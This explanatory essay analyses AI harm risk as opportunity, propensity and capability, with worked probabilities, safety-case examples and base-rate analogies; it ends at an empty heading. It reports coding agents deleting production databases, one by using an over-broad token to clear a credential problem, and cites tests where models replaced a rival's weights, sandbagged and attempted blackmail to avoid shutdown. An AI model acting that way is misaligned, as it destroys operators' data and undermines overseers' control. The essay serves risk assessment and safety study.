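# Estimating the Probability of Harmful Behaviour Given a Capability

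## Capability, opportunity and propensity

Risk assessors want to know how severe a possible harm would be and how likely it is. When the harm would come from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, evaluators usually begin by testing ability. They give the system a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, and record whether it succeeds. Success shows that the system can do the task, but how often it will do so in ordinary use is a separate and harder question. For example, almost no engineers with an administrator's password delete their employer's records, although any of them could do so on any working day.

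*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, says that assessors cannot judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm without knowing the system's propensity to use it. It adds that the science of measuring capabilities and propensities is still young.

### Splitting the probability

The quantity the assessor wants is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The notation is P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

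P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

for any B whose probability is above zero. Suppose an agent can reach a company's database in 100 of 10,000 tasks and deletes it in 2 of them. The probability of deletion given access is 2 in 100. The probability of deletion per task is 2 in 10,000. Both figures are correct, and anyone who mistakes one for the other is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Doing the same again with a third event gives the chain rule:

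P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule is exact. It does not require the events to be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier events as given.

For an agent to commit a harmful act in the course of a task, the act must be open to it, it must attempt the act, and the attempt must succeed. The chain rule then gives

P(harmful act) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

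(Strictly, the last factor should also be conditional on opportunity, but an attempt counts here only where the act was open to the agent, so the shorter form loses nothing.)

The first factor, opportunity, depends largely on the people who deploy the agent, since they give it passwords, tools and permissions. The middle factor is the agent's propensity, the probability that it attempts the act when it is able to and has the chance. The last factor is its capability, the probability that it succeeds at the act if it tries. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes capability from propensity in nearly the same way. In that paper, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. The paper's example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody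 in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

Take an AI agent that could delete a production database, the live store of records on which a business runs. Let the opportunity arise in 1% of its tasks, let the agent attempt the deletion in 1 of every 10,000 opportunities, and let half of its attempts succeed. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

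That is 5 harmful acts per 10 million tasks. Counting the events gives the same answer, since 10 million tasks contain 100,000 opportunities, which lead to 10 attempts, of which 5 succeed.

The factors do not have equal room to move. An agent that never fumbled an attempt would raise the count from 5 to 10 and no further, because a probability stops at 1. An agent with ten times the propensity would raise it to 50. An administrator who cut the opportunities from 1% of tasks to 0.01% would bring it down to 5 per billion. So once an agent is fairly competent at an act, most of the remaining uncertainty about the risk sits in the other two factors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect behavioural tendencies to matter more for a related reason, namely that gaps in ability will block fewer and fewer dangerous acts. (The sums above hold the other factors still while one changes. In practice a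 gain in capability may alter propensity too.)

Deletions of this kind have happened. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on all changes, destroying data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur testing it. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the agent did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to Techzine, the opportunity arose while the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy for trying things out. The agent ran into a problem with credentials, looked for its own fix and used an access token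 that the company had meant for a limited function but that carried broad permissions.

Someone reviewing PocketOS's set-up beforehand might well have estimated the first factor as zero, and the case shows the risk of doing so. However, neither this case nor the Replit case provides a rate, because the reports count deletions and leave out the tasks in which an agent had the same access and left the data alone.

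### What a probability has to name

"The chance that this agent causes harm is one in a million" is meaningless unless the reader knows which harm is meant and whether the chance is per task, per deployment or per year. The reader also needs to know whether the figure covers one installation or every copy of the model, and what safeguards were running.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) fill in these blanks in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their example, a fictional robotics firm, RobotCorp, wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim is that the agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss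 above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the whole life of the products built with the agent's help. The claim covers every configuration of the agent that RobotCorp runs during those three months, including updates. A configuration consists of a model version, a set of permissions and a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In the branch of the argument that relies on reviewing the agent's code, the claim covers only one specified configuration, and after any change the firm must validate that claim again before the agent may add code to the product.

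The way this risk is stated is hard to fault, but the estimate itself is worth little. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge in their list of unresolved problems that nothing supports the choice of 1 in 10,000.

A per-task probability can make an agent look much safer than it is, because small risks add up over many tasks. The agent in the example has a 5 in 10 million chance of deleting a database on each task. If every deleted database counted as unacceptable harm, the agent would reach RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 per quarter after about 200 tasks.

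Safeguards enter mainly through the last factor, and here a published relative of the three-factor formula is useful. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider scheming, by which they mean an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, covertly and strategically. They write the probability that a scheming system causes an unacceptable outcome at some point in its lifecycle as

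P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

Both the order and the kind of probability differ from those in the database formula. The 1% of tasks that offer an opportunity is a frequency, which an administrator could check by counting. P(can scheme) concerns a single system that either has the ability or lacks it, so the probability measures the assessor's uncertainty. Balesni and colleagues offer the product as a way to organise an argument, and they warn that numerical estimates made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

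Their last factor can be low for two reasons. The system may be too weak to do serious damage even without safeguards, or it may be strong enough but stopped by them. If an assessor reports only the number, readers can't tell which reason applies, and a figure that depends on safeguards no longer holds once someone switches them off. The 0.5 in the database example is ambiguous in the same way. It might describe a clumsy agent, or a skilful one facing a confirmation prompt that catches half of its commands.

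Balesni and colleagues also decline to rest a safety case on the middle factor, because they think the science behind such arguments is too immature. Barrett and colleagues do the same, assuming that RobotCorp's agent has bad aims. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats from a firm's own staff, treats capability, opportunity and motivation as the precursors of a malign act, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the RobotCorp case barely addresses motivation.

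Setting propensity to 1 is a sound way to get an upper bound, but the bound may be too high to be acceptable. In the database example, the agent would delete a database in 5 of every 1,000 tasks, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. A firm that can tolerate the upper bound does not need to measure propensity. Few firms could tolerate this one, so they must either strengthen the safeguards or learn more about how the agent tends to behave.

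### Where the intent lies

A database can disappear because the agent was pursuing an end of its own, because it blundered, or because a person told it to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, files these under misalignment, mistakes and misuse, and adds a further group, structural risks, for which it expects each case to need its own remedy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

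The PocketOS deletion appears to have been a mistake. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misread a routine task, and the company suffered a 30-hour outage. The three-factor formula still applies if "attempt" means issuing the command, whatever the agent thought the command would do, so the agent doesn't need to intend harm. It was able to delete a database but misjudged whether it should. Google DeepMind's researchers expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary engineering practices, especially testing, work well when no adversary is trying to defeat them. Their judgement does not extend to less severe harm.

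When a person asks for the harm, the intent lies with that person, and the middle factor has to be split again into the probability that somebody makes the request and the probability that the system complies. Only the second is a fact about the system, since the first depends on who has access and what they want. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from human attackers, multiplies the probabilities of success at each step an attack needs, and expresses the risk as expected losses per year. Comparing that figure with a rate per task also requires knowing how many attackers there are, how often they try and what each success costs the victim.

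A single number for an agent's "propensity to harm" would therefore combine tendencies that can move in opposite directions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems, or giving them the goals their makers intend, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Training that makes a system less likely to initiate harm may also make it more likely to carry out a criminal's instructions.

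To get a total, an assessor has to add the branches without counting any scenario twice. Barrett and colleagues divide RobotCorp's total of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, and they assign each scenario to the branch of its dominant cause. They have not yet tried this rule on mixed cases, so it is not clear how well it handles them. Their own comparison with insider threats found several such cases, including an outsider who manipulates the agent and an agent that works with a malign employee.

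### From threat perception to propensity

The idea of multiplying capability by intent is older than AI evaluation. Defence analysts have long used it to assess threats, and Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". If either term is zero, the product is zero too, so a state can calm its rival by giving up its weapons or its hostile aims. Singer wrote during the Cold War, in a discussion that ended with a proposal to place weapons in the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the threat eventually ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, even though the capability remained.

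Singer's equation describes what one side perceives. Its terms have no units, it leaves out opportunity, and its second term is a guess about what another party intends. Propensity, by contrast, is a rate of behaviour, which an evaluator can in principle estimate without deciding whether an AI system wants anything.

Evaluators of AI spent most of their early effort on capability. The separate study of propensity has since found its way into regulation: CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI expects providers to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they look for sources of risk. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, then gave the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of ability, which they took from educational testing,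 the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. Propensities do not work like that, because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both lose by it though neither lacks the ability to do the sum. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accordingly give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and make success proportional to a product of two curves:

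σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

This is high when the propensity θ lies between the limits and falls off outside them. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve approaches 1 everywhere, leaving the ordinary model of ability. In experiments on six families of language models, propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method to more traits.

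The θ in this work is a position on a scale, such as the one from reckless to cautious, and not the middle factor of the three-factor formula. An assessor who knows that an agent leans towards risk still has to specify the situation and find out what the agent does in it before concluding that it attempts the deletion in, say, 1 of 10,000 opportunities.

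## The claim that a capable agent would never misbehave

Once an agent is competent at a harmful act and has the access to carry it out, the risk depends mostly on its propensity. People who are confident that nothing will go wrong put propensity at or near zero, usually for one of four reasons: the agent is too intelligent to do such a thing, it has no reason to, its developers trained it not to, or it has never done so. Each reason has some force, but each also needs a further premise, usually unstated, and the estimate is no more reliable than that premise.

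### Too intelligent to do it

The psychologist Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer that sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2015) argued in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that such a machine makes no sense. A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers' objections to the drip would be overwhelming evidence that it had. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as certain to be correct, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He adds that a machine that made this assumption would probably have made it throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous. In terms of the three-factor formula, he claims that the propensity for grossly unwanted acts falls to almost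 nothing once capability is high enough.

This argument works only if an agent that acts against its makers' wishes is making a mistake by its own standards. A reply to Loosemore, under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, argues that it need not be. On this view, the machine fully understands that its programmers did not want the drip and that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want, so it has no false belief for the evidence to correct. Similarly, a chess program that learned how badly its opponent wanted to win would not start losing on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose scenarios Loosemore was attacking, makes the same distinction in a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He says his argument was about what people need to get a superintelligence to value, and that he never meant it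 would fail to understand human values.

This reply rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) summarises it as the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between an agent's intelligence and its final goals, meaning the ends it values for their own sake. Training a system to be very good at finding means to ends does not guarantee that it has any particular ends, such as human welfare. The thesis gives no reason to expect bad goals, and people who reject the wider case for alarm can accept it. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), a critic who found most of the terminology too "jargony" to judge still agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

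Loosemore replies that developers build sanity checks into their systems all the time and could easily rank efficiency below the programmers' wishes. If they do, the low propensity to misbehave comes from the checks and ranking that developers added, and intelligence only helps these work.

A newer version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws on work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Nobody had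 to write those reasons into its goal, and a system trained on human writing may pick up human scruples along with human knowledge. If so, the dopamine machine would be a poor guide to how language models behave.

However, GPT-4o was describing what it would do, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, in their paper on questionnaire responses, warn against using such descriptions to measure how agents act. Also, if the scruples did come from the training text, the argument has become one about training and should be judged as such.

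### No reason to do it

The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that the danger "is not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". Anyone who takes this literally will put the machine's own propensity for harm at zero and look for the risk among its users, although Wiener does not say that a machine would never misbehave. That inference assumes that an agent has a reason to do harm only if it or its user ultimately wants harm.

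The instrumental convergence thesis contradicts this claim. In Bostrom's version, which Thorstad and Tarsney both quote, some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are survival, resources and information. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Many of these examples are forms of power, meaning the ability to bring about what one wants.

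A small example based on Tarsney's set-up shows how to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. The first lets it pick either of two outcomes, and the second leads to a single third outcome. We know nothing about its preferences, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. The agent will then take the first door with probability 2/3. If the first door led to 99 outcomes and the second to one, the probability would be 99/100, so an agent with random goals will usually choose the action that leaves it more options.

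Tarsney works with decision trees that include chance events, defines power in several ways, and finds that power is a convergent goal to some degree under each definition. He also proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power unless we know something about what the agent wants. For example, whether a large sum of money gives an agent more power than a seat in parliament depends on the agent's plans. In such cases, convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, as the 99-to-1 doors would suggest. The analysis assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney admits is a substantive assumption.

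Earlier proofs needed more assumptions. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as its average value across many reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites their result that the best policies for random reward functions tend to move towards high-power states. Tarsney objects that such theorems make specific assumptions about the agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time.

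Other philosophers doubt earlier steps in the argument. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but, according to Tarsney, does not count power among them. Thorstad objects that even if power would help many agents, it does not follow that many will pursue it, and even if they do, it does not follow that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

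I think that last point is correct as far as it goes, but it cannot justify a propensity of zero. Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as primarily negative, in that both philosophers find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but do not claim to show that it is false. Refuting an argument that a probability is high leaves the probability unknown.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI catastrophe, agree that the strength of the convergence arguments is still under investigation. They suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming more about the agent's surroundings. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe. An assessor would then need to estimate how likely the AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely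 people are to treat it this way, and how likely a catastrophe is given both.

Most harmful acts don't require an ambitious goal. The PocketOS agent was only trying to get past a credential problem. Any agent with a task has a reason to remove whatever blocks the task, and sometimes the obstacle will be something its owner wants to keep.

### Trained not to do it

Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), expects future gains in capability to resemble past ones and "not completely break the existing alignment techniques". A careless version of this claim is that an agent won't do harm because its developers trained it not to. This reasoning depends on the training having rewarded what the developers wanted, and on the resulting behaviour carrying over to situations the training did not include.

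Both assumptions have failed in simple systems, and Thorstad collects examples. In one, the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Their agent earned its reward by minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the reward was fine but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

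Thorstad thinks such failures become less likely as training becomes broader. A system that has learned from text on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and he expects the range of misgeneralisations to narrow with experience, as it does in humans. This is the strongest argument for relying on training, and it supports a low propensity for harmful behaviour in situations that resemble the training.

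The trouble is with acts that nobody sees. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that power-seeking often produces useful results, which earn rewards, so negative feedback on the visible cases could inadvertently teach a system to seek power discreetly or where monitoring is weak. Suppose training cuts the rate of some harmful act from 1 in 100 opportunities to 1 in a million when people are watching, and leaves it at 1 in 100 when they are not. If half of the opportunities in real use go unwatched, the overall rate is

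0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005

or 1 in 200. The developers, who see only the watched cases, would put it at 1 in a million. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the argument shows that training usually has this effect. But anyone who infers a tiny propensity from successful training is assuming that it does not.

Tarsney concludes that if agents have a default tendency to pursue something, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that they have removed that tendency. He is unsure whether removing it reliably will be hard.

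### Never done it before

Thorstad also writes that no existing example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree needed for agents to pursue the catastrophic disempowerment of humanity. His claim covers only one kind of failure and a very high level of harm. Within those limits, it is a fair point against people who treat the tomato agent as a sign of coming catastrophe.

A clean record supports a general claim of near-zero propensity only if the future resembles the past. An agent may never have deleted a production database because it never had access to one, or because it lacked the skill to find the command. The record is much stronger evidence if the agent had many opportunities to do the harmful act, under the pressures it will face in use.

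Cappelen and colleagues list tests in which current models plotted to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with their own, pretended to be less able than they were, and attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. None of this amounts to a catastrophe, so it doesn't contradict Thorstad's sentence, but it does contradict the broader claim that "AI models have never done anything like that".

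### From "it can" to "it will"

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, named it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Somebody observes that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of them. The person has inferred the outcome from capability without considering motive.

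His serious examples include the arguments that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, that we should build one because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives, and that people will have nothing to do because computers will be able to do nearly every job better. Each argument also needs the premise that the AI would decide to do what it could do. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in the claim that friendly AI is impossible because a powerful system could rewrite any constraint in its own code. The ability to change its goals would not give it a motive to do so. Similarly, he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

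Setting the probability of an attempt to 1 in the three-factor formula gives a valid upper bound. The fallacy amounts to treating that bound as an estimate.

Not every prediction of disaster commits the fallacy. Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* criticises predictions of strongly utopian or dystopian outcomes from superhuman AI when they come without supporting argument. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on it, reads the fallacy too broadly when he takes it to cover anybody who makes such predictions. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to supply the missing motive, so anyone who thinks the attempt is bad has to object to its content. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this kind of objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It complains that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies and offers no theory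 that data could test. A motive that rests only on a parable is better than none, but it is not enough to justify a probability near 1.

Yudkowsky says that dividing an agent into capability and motive is useful, but that it is a human way of looking at things and other systems may not divide so neatly. Propensity avoids some of this difficulty because it is a rate of behaviour.

### All possible minds

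Many claims on both sides begin with "AIs will" or "no AI would". Yudkowsky warns against them because the term "artificial intelligence" covers every possible mind other than the few kinds that biology has produced, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. A claim about all of these minds fails if there is one exception, so it is harder to support than a claim about at least one mind, which a single example would prove.

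The arithmetic is lopsided even for quite small collections. Suppose there are 10,000 possible designs and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that would misbehave in some specified way. The probability that none of them would is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. The probability that at least one would is 99.995%. So "no AI would ever do this" is almost certainly false, and yet any given design is 99.9% likely to behave. (Real designs share methods and training data, so their chances are not independent, and the true figures would be less extreme.)

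If the claim that all capable minds would be kind is weak, the claim that all of them would be hostile is weak for the same reason. Yudkowsky makes this point against people who say that friendly AI cannot exist. He argues that they are making a claim about every possible mind, and that some human minds are already counterexamples.

Little follows from the claim that some possible mind would be dangerous, because companies do not pick designs at random. A commenter on MinibearRex's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argued that how common torturing AIs are among all possible minds has almost no bearing on the odds that anybody builds one, because a builder would have to choose such a design or arrive at it through a small error while aiming for a good one. An assessor therefore has to ask about the systems that people build and run.

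### What "never" commits a speaker to

In ordinary speech "it would never do that" means that the speaker would be surprised. Taken as an estimate, it means a probability of zero, and no evidence can move a zero. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any evidence that could occur. An assessor who really gave zero probability to the agent ever deleting a database would have to keep that probability at zero even after seeing a log of the agent deleting one.

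Very few people mean "never" literally, but even "almost certainly never" is a strong claim when an agent gets many chances. If an agent's propensity to misbehave is p at each of N independent opportunities, the probability that it makes no attempt is (1 − p)^N. With 10 million opportunities in a year, p must be about 5 in a billion or less for a 95% chance of no attempts. An agent with a propensity of 1 in 10,000, which most people would call well behaved, would make about 1,000 attempts in that year.

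The argument for "never" may also be wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that training has removed a tendency, and thinks that if it hasn't, the agent will act on it in 1 of 100 opportunities. The average propensity is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, all of it from the 1% chance that the tendency remains.

Consider the sentence "This coding agent would never delete a live database, because its developers trained it not to." With invented numbers, an estimate that could replace it might read as follows:

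"Across all copies of version 3 that customers run this quarter, an agent with a token that permits deletion will issue a deletion command in about 1 of every million tasks that go smoothly, and in about 1 of every 10,000 tasks in which a credential fails and deletion would clear the obstacle. Credentials fail in about 2% of the tasks where the agent holds such a token."

This names the system, the opportunity, the pressure and the rate, and it can be wrong in ways that somebody could discover. The overall propensity is

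0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000003

or 3 in a million. Two thirds of the expected attempts come from the 2% of tasks with a failed credential, so a tester who tried only smooth tasks would underestimate the rate by a factor of three.

Sometimes an estimate very close to zero is justified. Yudkowsky's example is a bridge that will carry vehicles of up to 30 tons. Civil engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary structure would hold that weight, but they only need to choose one design that they understand and build in a safety margin. Engineers can likewise rely on a computer chip to multiply correctly because they choose designs they understand.

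For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent at present is control over opportunity. If the agent's credentials cannot reach the production database, and somebody has checked what every token in its environment permits, the probability of a deletion is very low whatever the agent is inclined to do. PocketOS shows why the checking matters. A claim of near-zero propensity is harder to defend on the same grounds because, as Thorstad notes, even current systems remain difficult to interpret. Without an understanding of how the agent works, the claim has to rest on its observed behaviour, across enough relevant opportunities to support such a low rate.

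## Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class, before anyone considers the details of the case at hand. An assessor can estimate the base rate of a harmful act by dividing the number of times it was observed by the number of comparable cases in which it could have happened. To judge how likely a particular coding agent is to delete a database, she might start with how often agents with similar access have deleted one, then adjust for what she knows about this agent.

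People tend to skip the first step when the details are interesting enough.

### Engineers and lawyers

For *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a panel had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the panel had described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred. Half of the participants judged how likely each man was to be an engineer and half judged how likely he was to be a lawyer, which made no difference to the results. They could earn a bonus for coming close to experts' estimates. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

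Jack sounds like an engineer, and it is reasonable to count that as evidence that he is one. But he is more likely to be an engineer if he comes from the group with 70 engineers than if he comes from the group with 30. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Before anyone reads a description, the odds that a person is an engineer are 70/30 in one group and 30/70 in the other. The first figure is 5.44 times the second, and the odds after reading should differ by the same factor, however strongly the description suggests an engineer. So if the correct probability for a description is 50% in the group with 30 engineers, it is about 84% in the group with 70. The average answers across all five descriptions were 50% for the group with 30 engineers and 55% for the group with 70.

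The subjects knew how to use the proportions. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. Kahneman and Tversky also gave them a description of a fictional man named Dick, which said he was 30 years old, married, able, motivated and well liked. The description was designed to be useless as evidence, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%, but the subjects disregarded the proportions and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

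People also made this mistake when they had little trust in the descriptions. In a companion study, 114 graduate students in psychology read a sketch of "Tom W.", based on a type of personality test. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although another group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities or education. When the psychology students were asked how often such tests would lead to a correct prediction, their median answer was 23%.

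Researchers later disputed how general the effect is. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) returned to the engineers and lawyers problem and argued that people's use of base rates depends on how they mentally represent the problem, particularly whether they see the description as a random draw. Kahneman and Tversky had only told their subjects that the draw was random. When people drew the descriptions themselves, their judgements came closer to Bayes' rule. Even the 1973 subjects gave the proportions some weight, since the gap of five percentage points was small but statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that people often give base rates too little weight, by an amount that varies with the task.

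The objection matters for AI because agents are not drawn at random from a reference class. An assessor who suspects that her agent is not typical of its class has a good reason to give the class less weight, but she still needs to say how much less. Like the description of Dick's motivation, a sales page's description of the agent as careful and reliable would fit a good agent and a bad one equally well.

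### What a positive test is worth

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence. With its denominator, P(E), written out in full, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose that 1% of models have some harmful tendency. A test catches 90% of the models that have it, and wrongly flags 10% of the models that don't. The test flags a model. The probability that the model has the tendency is

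0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. This surprises people who expected something near 90%, but counting shows why it is right. Of 10,000 models, 100 have the tendency and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless and the test flags 990 of those. That makes 1,080 flagged models, of which 90 have the tendency. The 90% is the probability of a flag given the tendency, and the assessor wants the probability of the tendency given a flag.

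The flag raises the probability that a model has the tendency from 1% to 8%, which may justify a closer look. Among the models that pass, only about 1 in 900 has it.

The same calculation is easier in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely from a model with the tendency as from one without it (90% against 10%), so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A second flag would bring the odds to 9 to 11, a probability of 45%, provided the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Running the same test again may only repeat a false alarm.

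With the same test, the probability that a flagged model has the tendency depends heavily on the base rate. It is about 0.9% if 1 in 1,000 models has the tendency, and 69% if 1 in 5 does. A better test will not settle a disagreement between two assessors who started from those base rates unless it is extremely accurate. They need to find out where each of them got the starting figure.

### Pilots and people with secrets

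In some human jobs, almost every worker is able to do great harm, but very few do. For example, any airline pilot could crash the aircraft on any flight.

Airlines flew roughly 350 million scheduled flights in the 2010s. Official investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed two of them: LAM Mozambique Airlines flight 470 in Namibia in November 2013, which killed all 33 people on board, and Germanwings flight 9525 in the French Alps in March 2015, which killed all 150. That is 1 in 175 million flights. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 and remains unexplained. Counting it as a third case would raise the rate by half, to about 1 in 117 million, because there are so few cases.

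The world had about 300,000 airline pilots at the time, or some 3 million pilot-years over the decade, so the two crashes come to 1 per 1.5 million pilot-years. This looks a hundred times worse than the rate per flight, although both rates count the same crashes.

Medical examiners screen pilots, and a colleague normally sits in the next seat, so neither figure measures the propensity of an unscreened pilot flying alone. In both crashes, the other pilot had left the cockpit, and the one who stayed kept him out. Suppose a pilot is alone for 1% of flying time (an invented figure). If the colleague's presence made no difference, the chance that both crashes would begin in that 1% would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so it very probably does make a difference. A pilot who waits to be alone presumably expects his colleague to stop him, so the colleague's presence reduces his opportunity from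 the whole flight to a few minutes. A colleague can also limit the damage. In 1982, the captain of Japan Airlines flight 350 put engines into reverse just before landing, and the crew fought him for the controls. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived.

The contribution of screening is much harder to estimate. Screening failed in the Germanwings case. The examiners knew that the co-pilot had once had severe depression, but he hid his later illness from the airline. Estimating how many crashes screening prevents would require the rate among unscreened airline pilots, which no airline will provide. The figure of 1 in 175 million therefore applies to screened pilots who usually have someone else in the cockpit, and an airline could not use it for unscreened pilots flying alone.

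Espionage gives a comparable figure for people with access to sensitive information. Roughly four million people held a US security clearance at the end of the 2010s, and prosecutors charged perhaps two to four current or former holders a year with spying for a foreign state, or between 1 in 2 million and 1 in a million per clearance per year. This figure includes only spies who were caught. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, on and off, for more than twenty years before his arrest, and nobody knows how many others the count leaves out. Many clearance holders also never see anything a foreign state would pay for, so the rate among people with a real opportunity is higher than this figure.

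### Which class the agent belongs to

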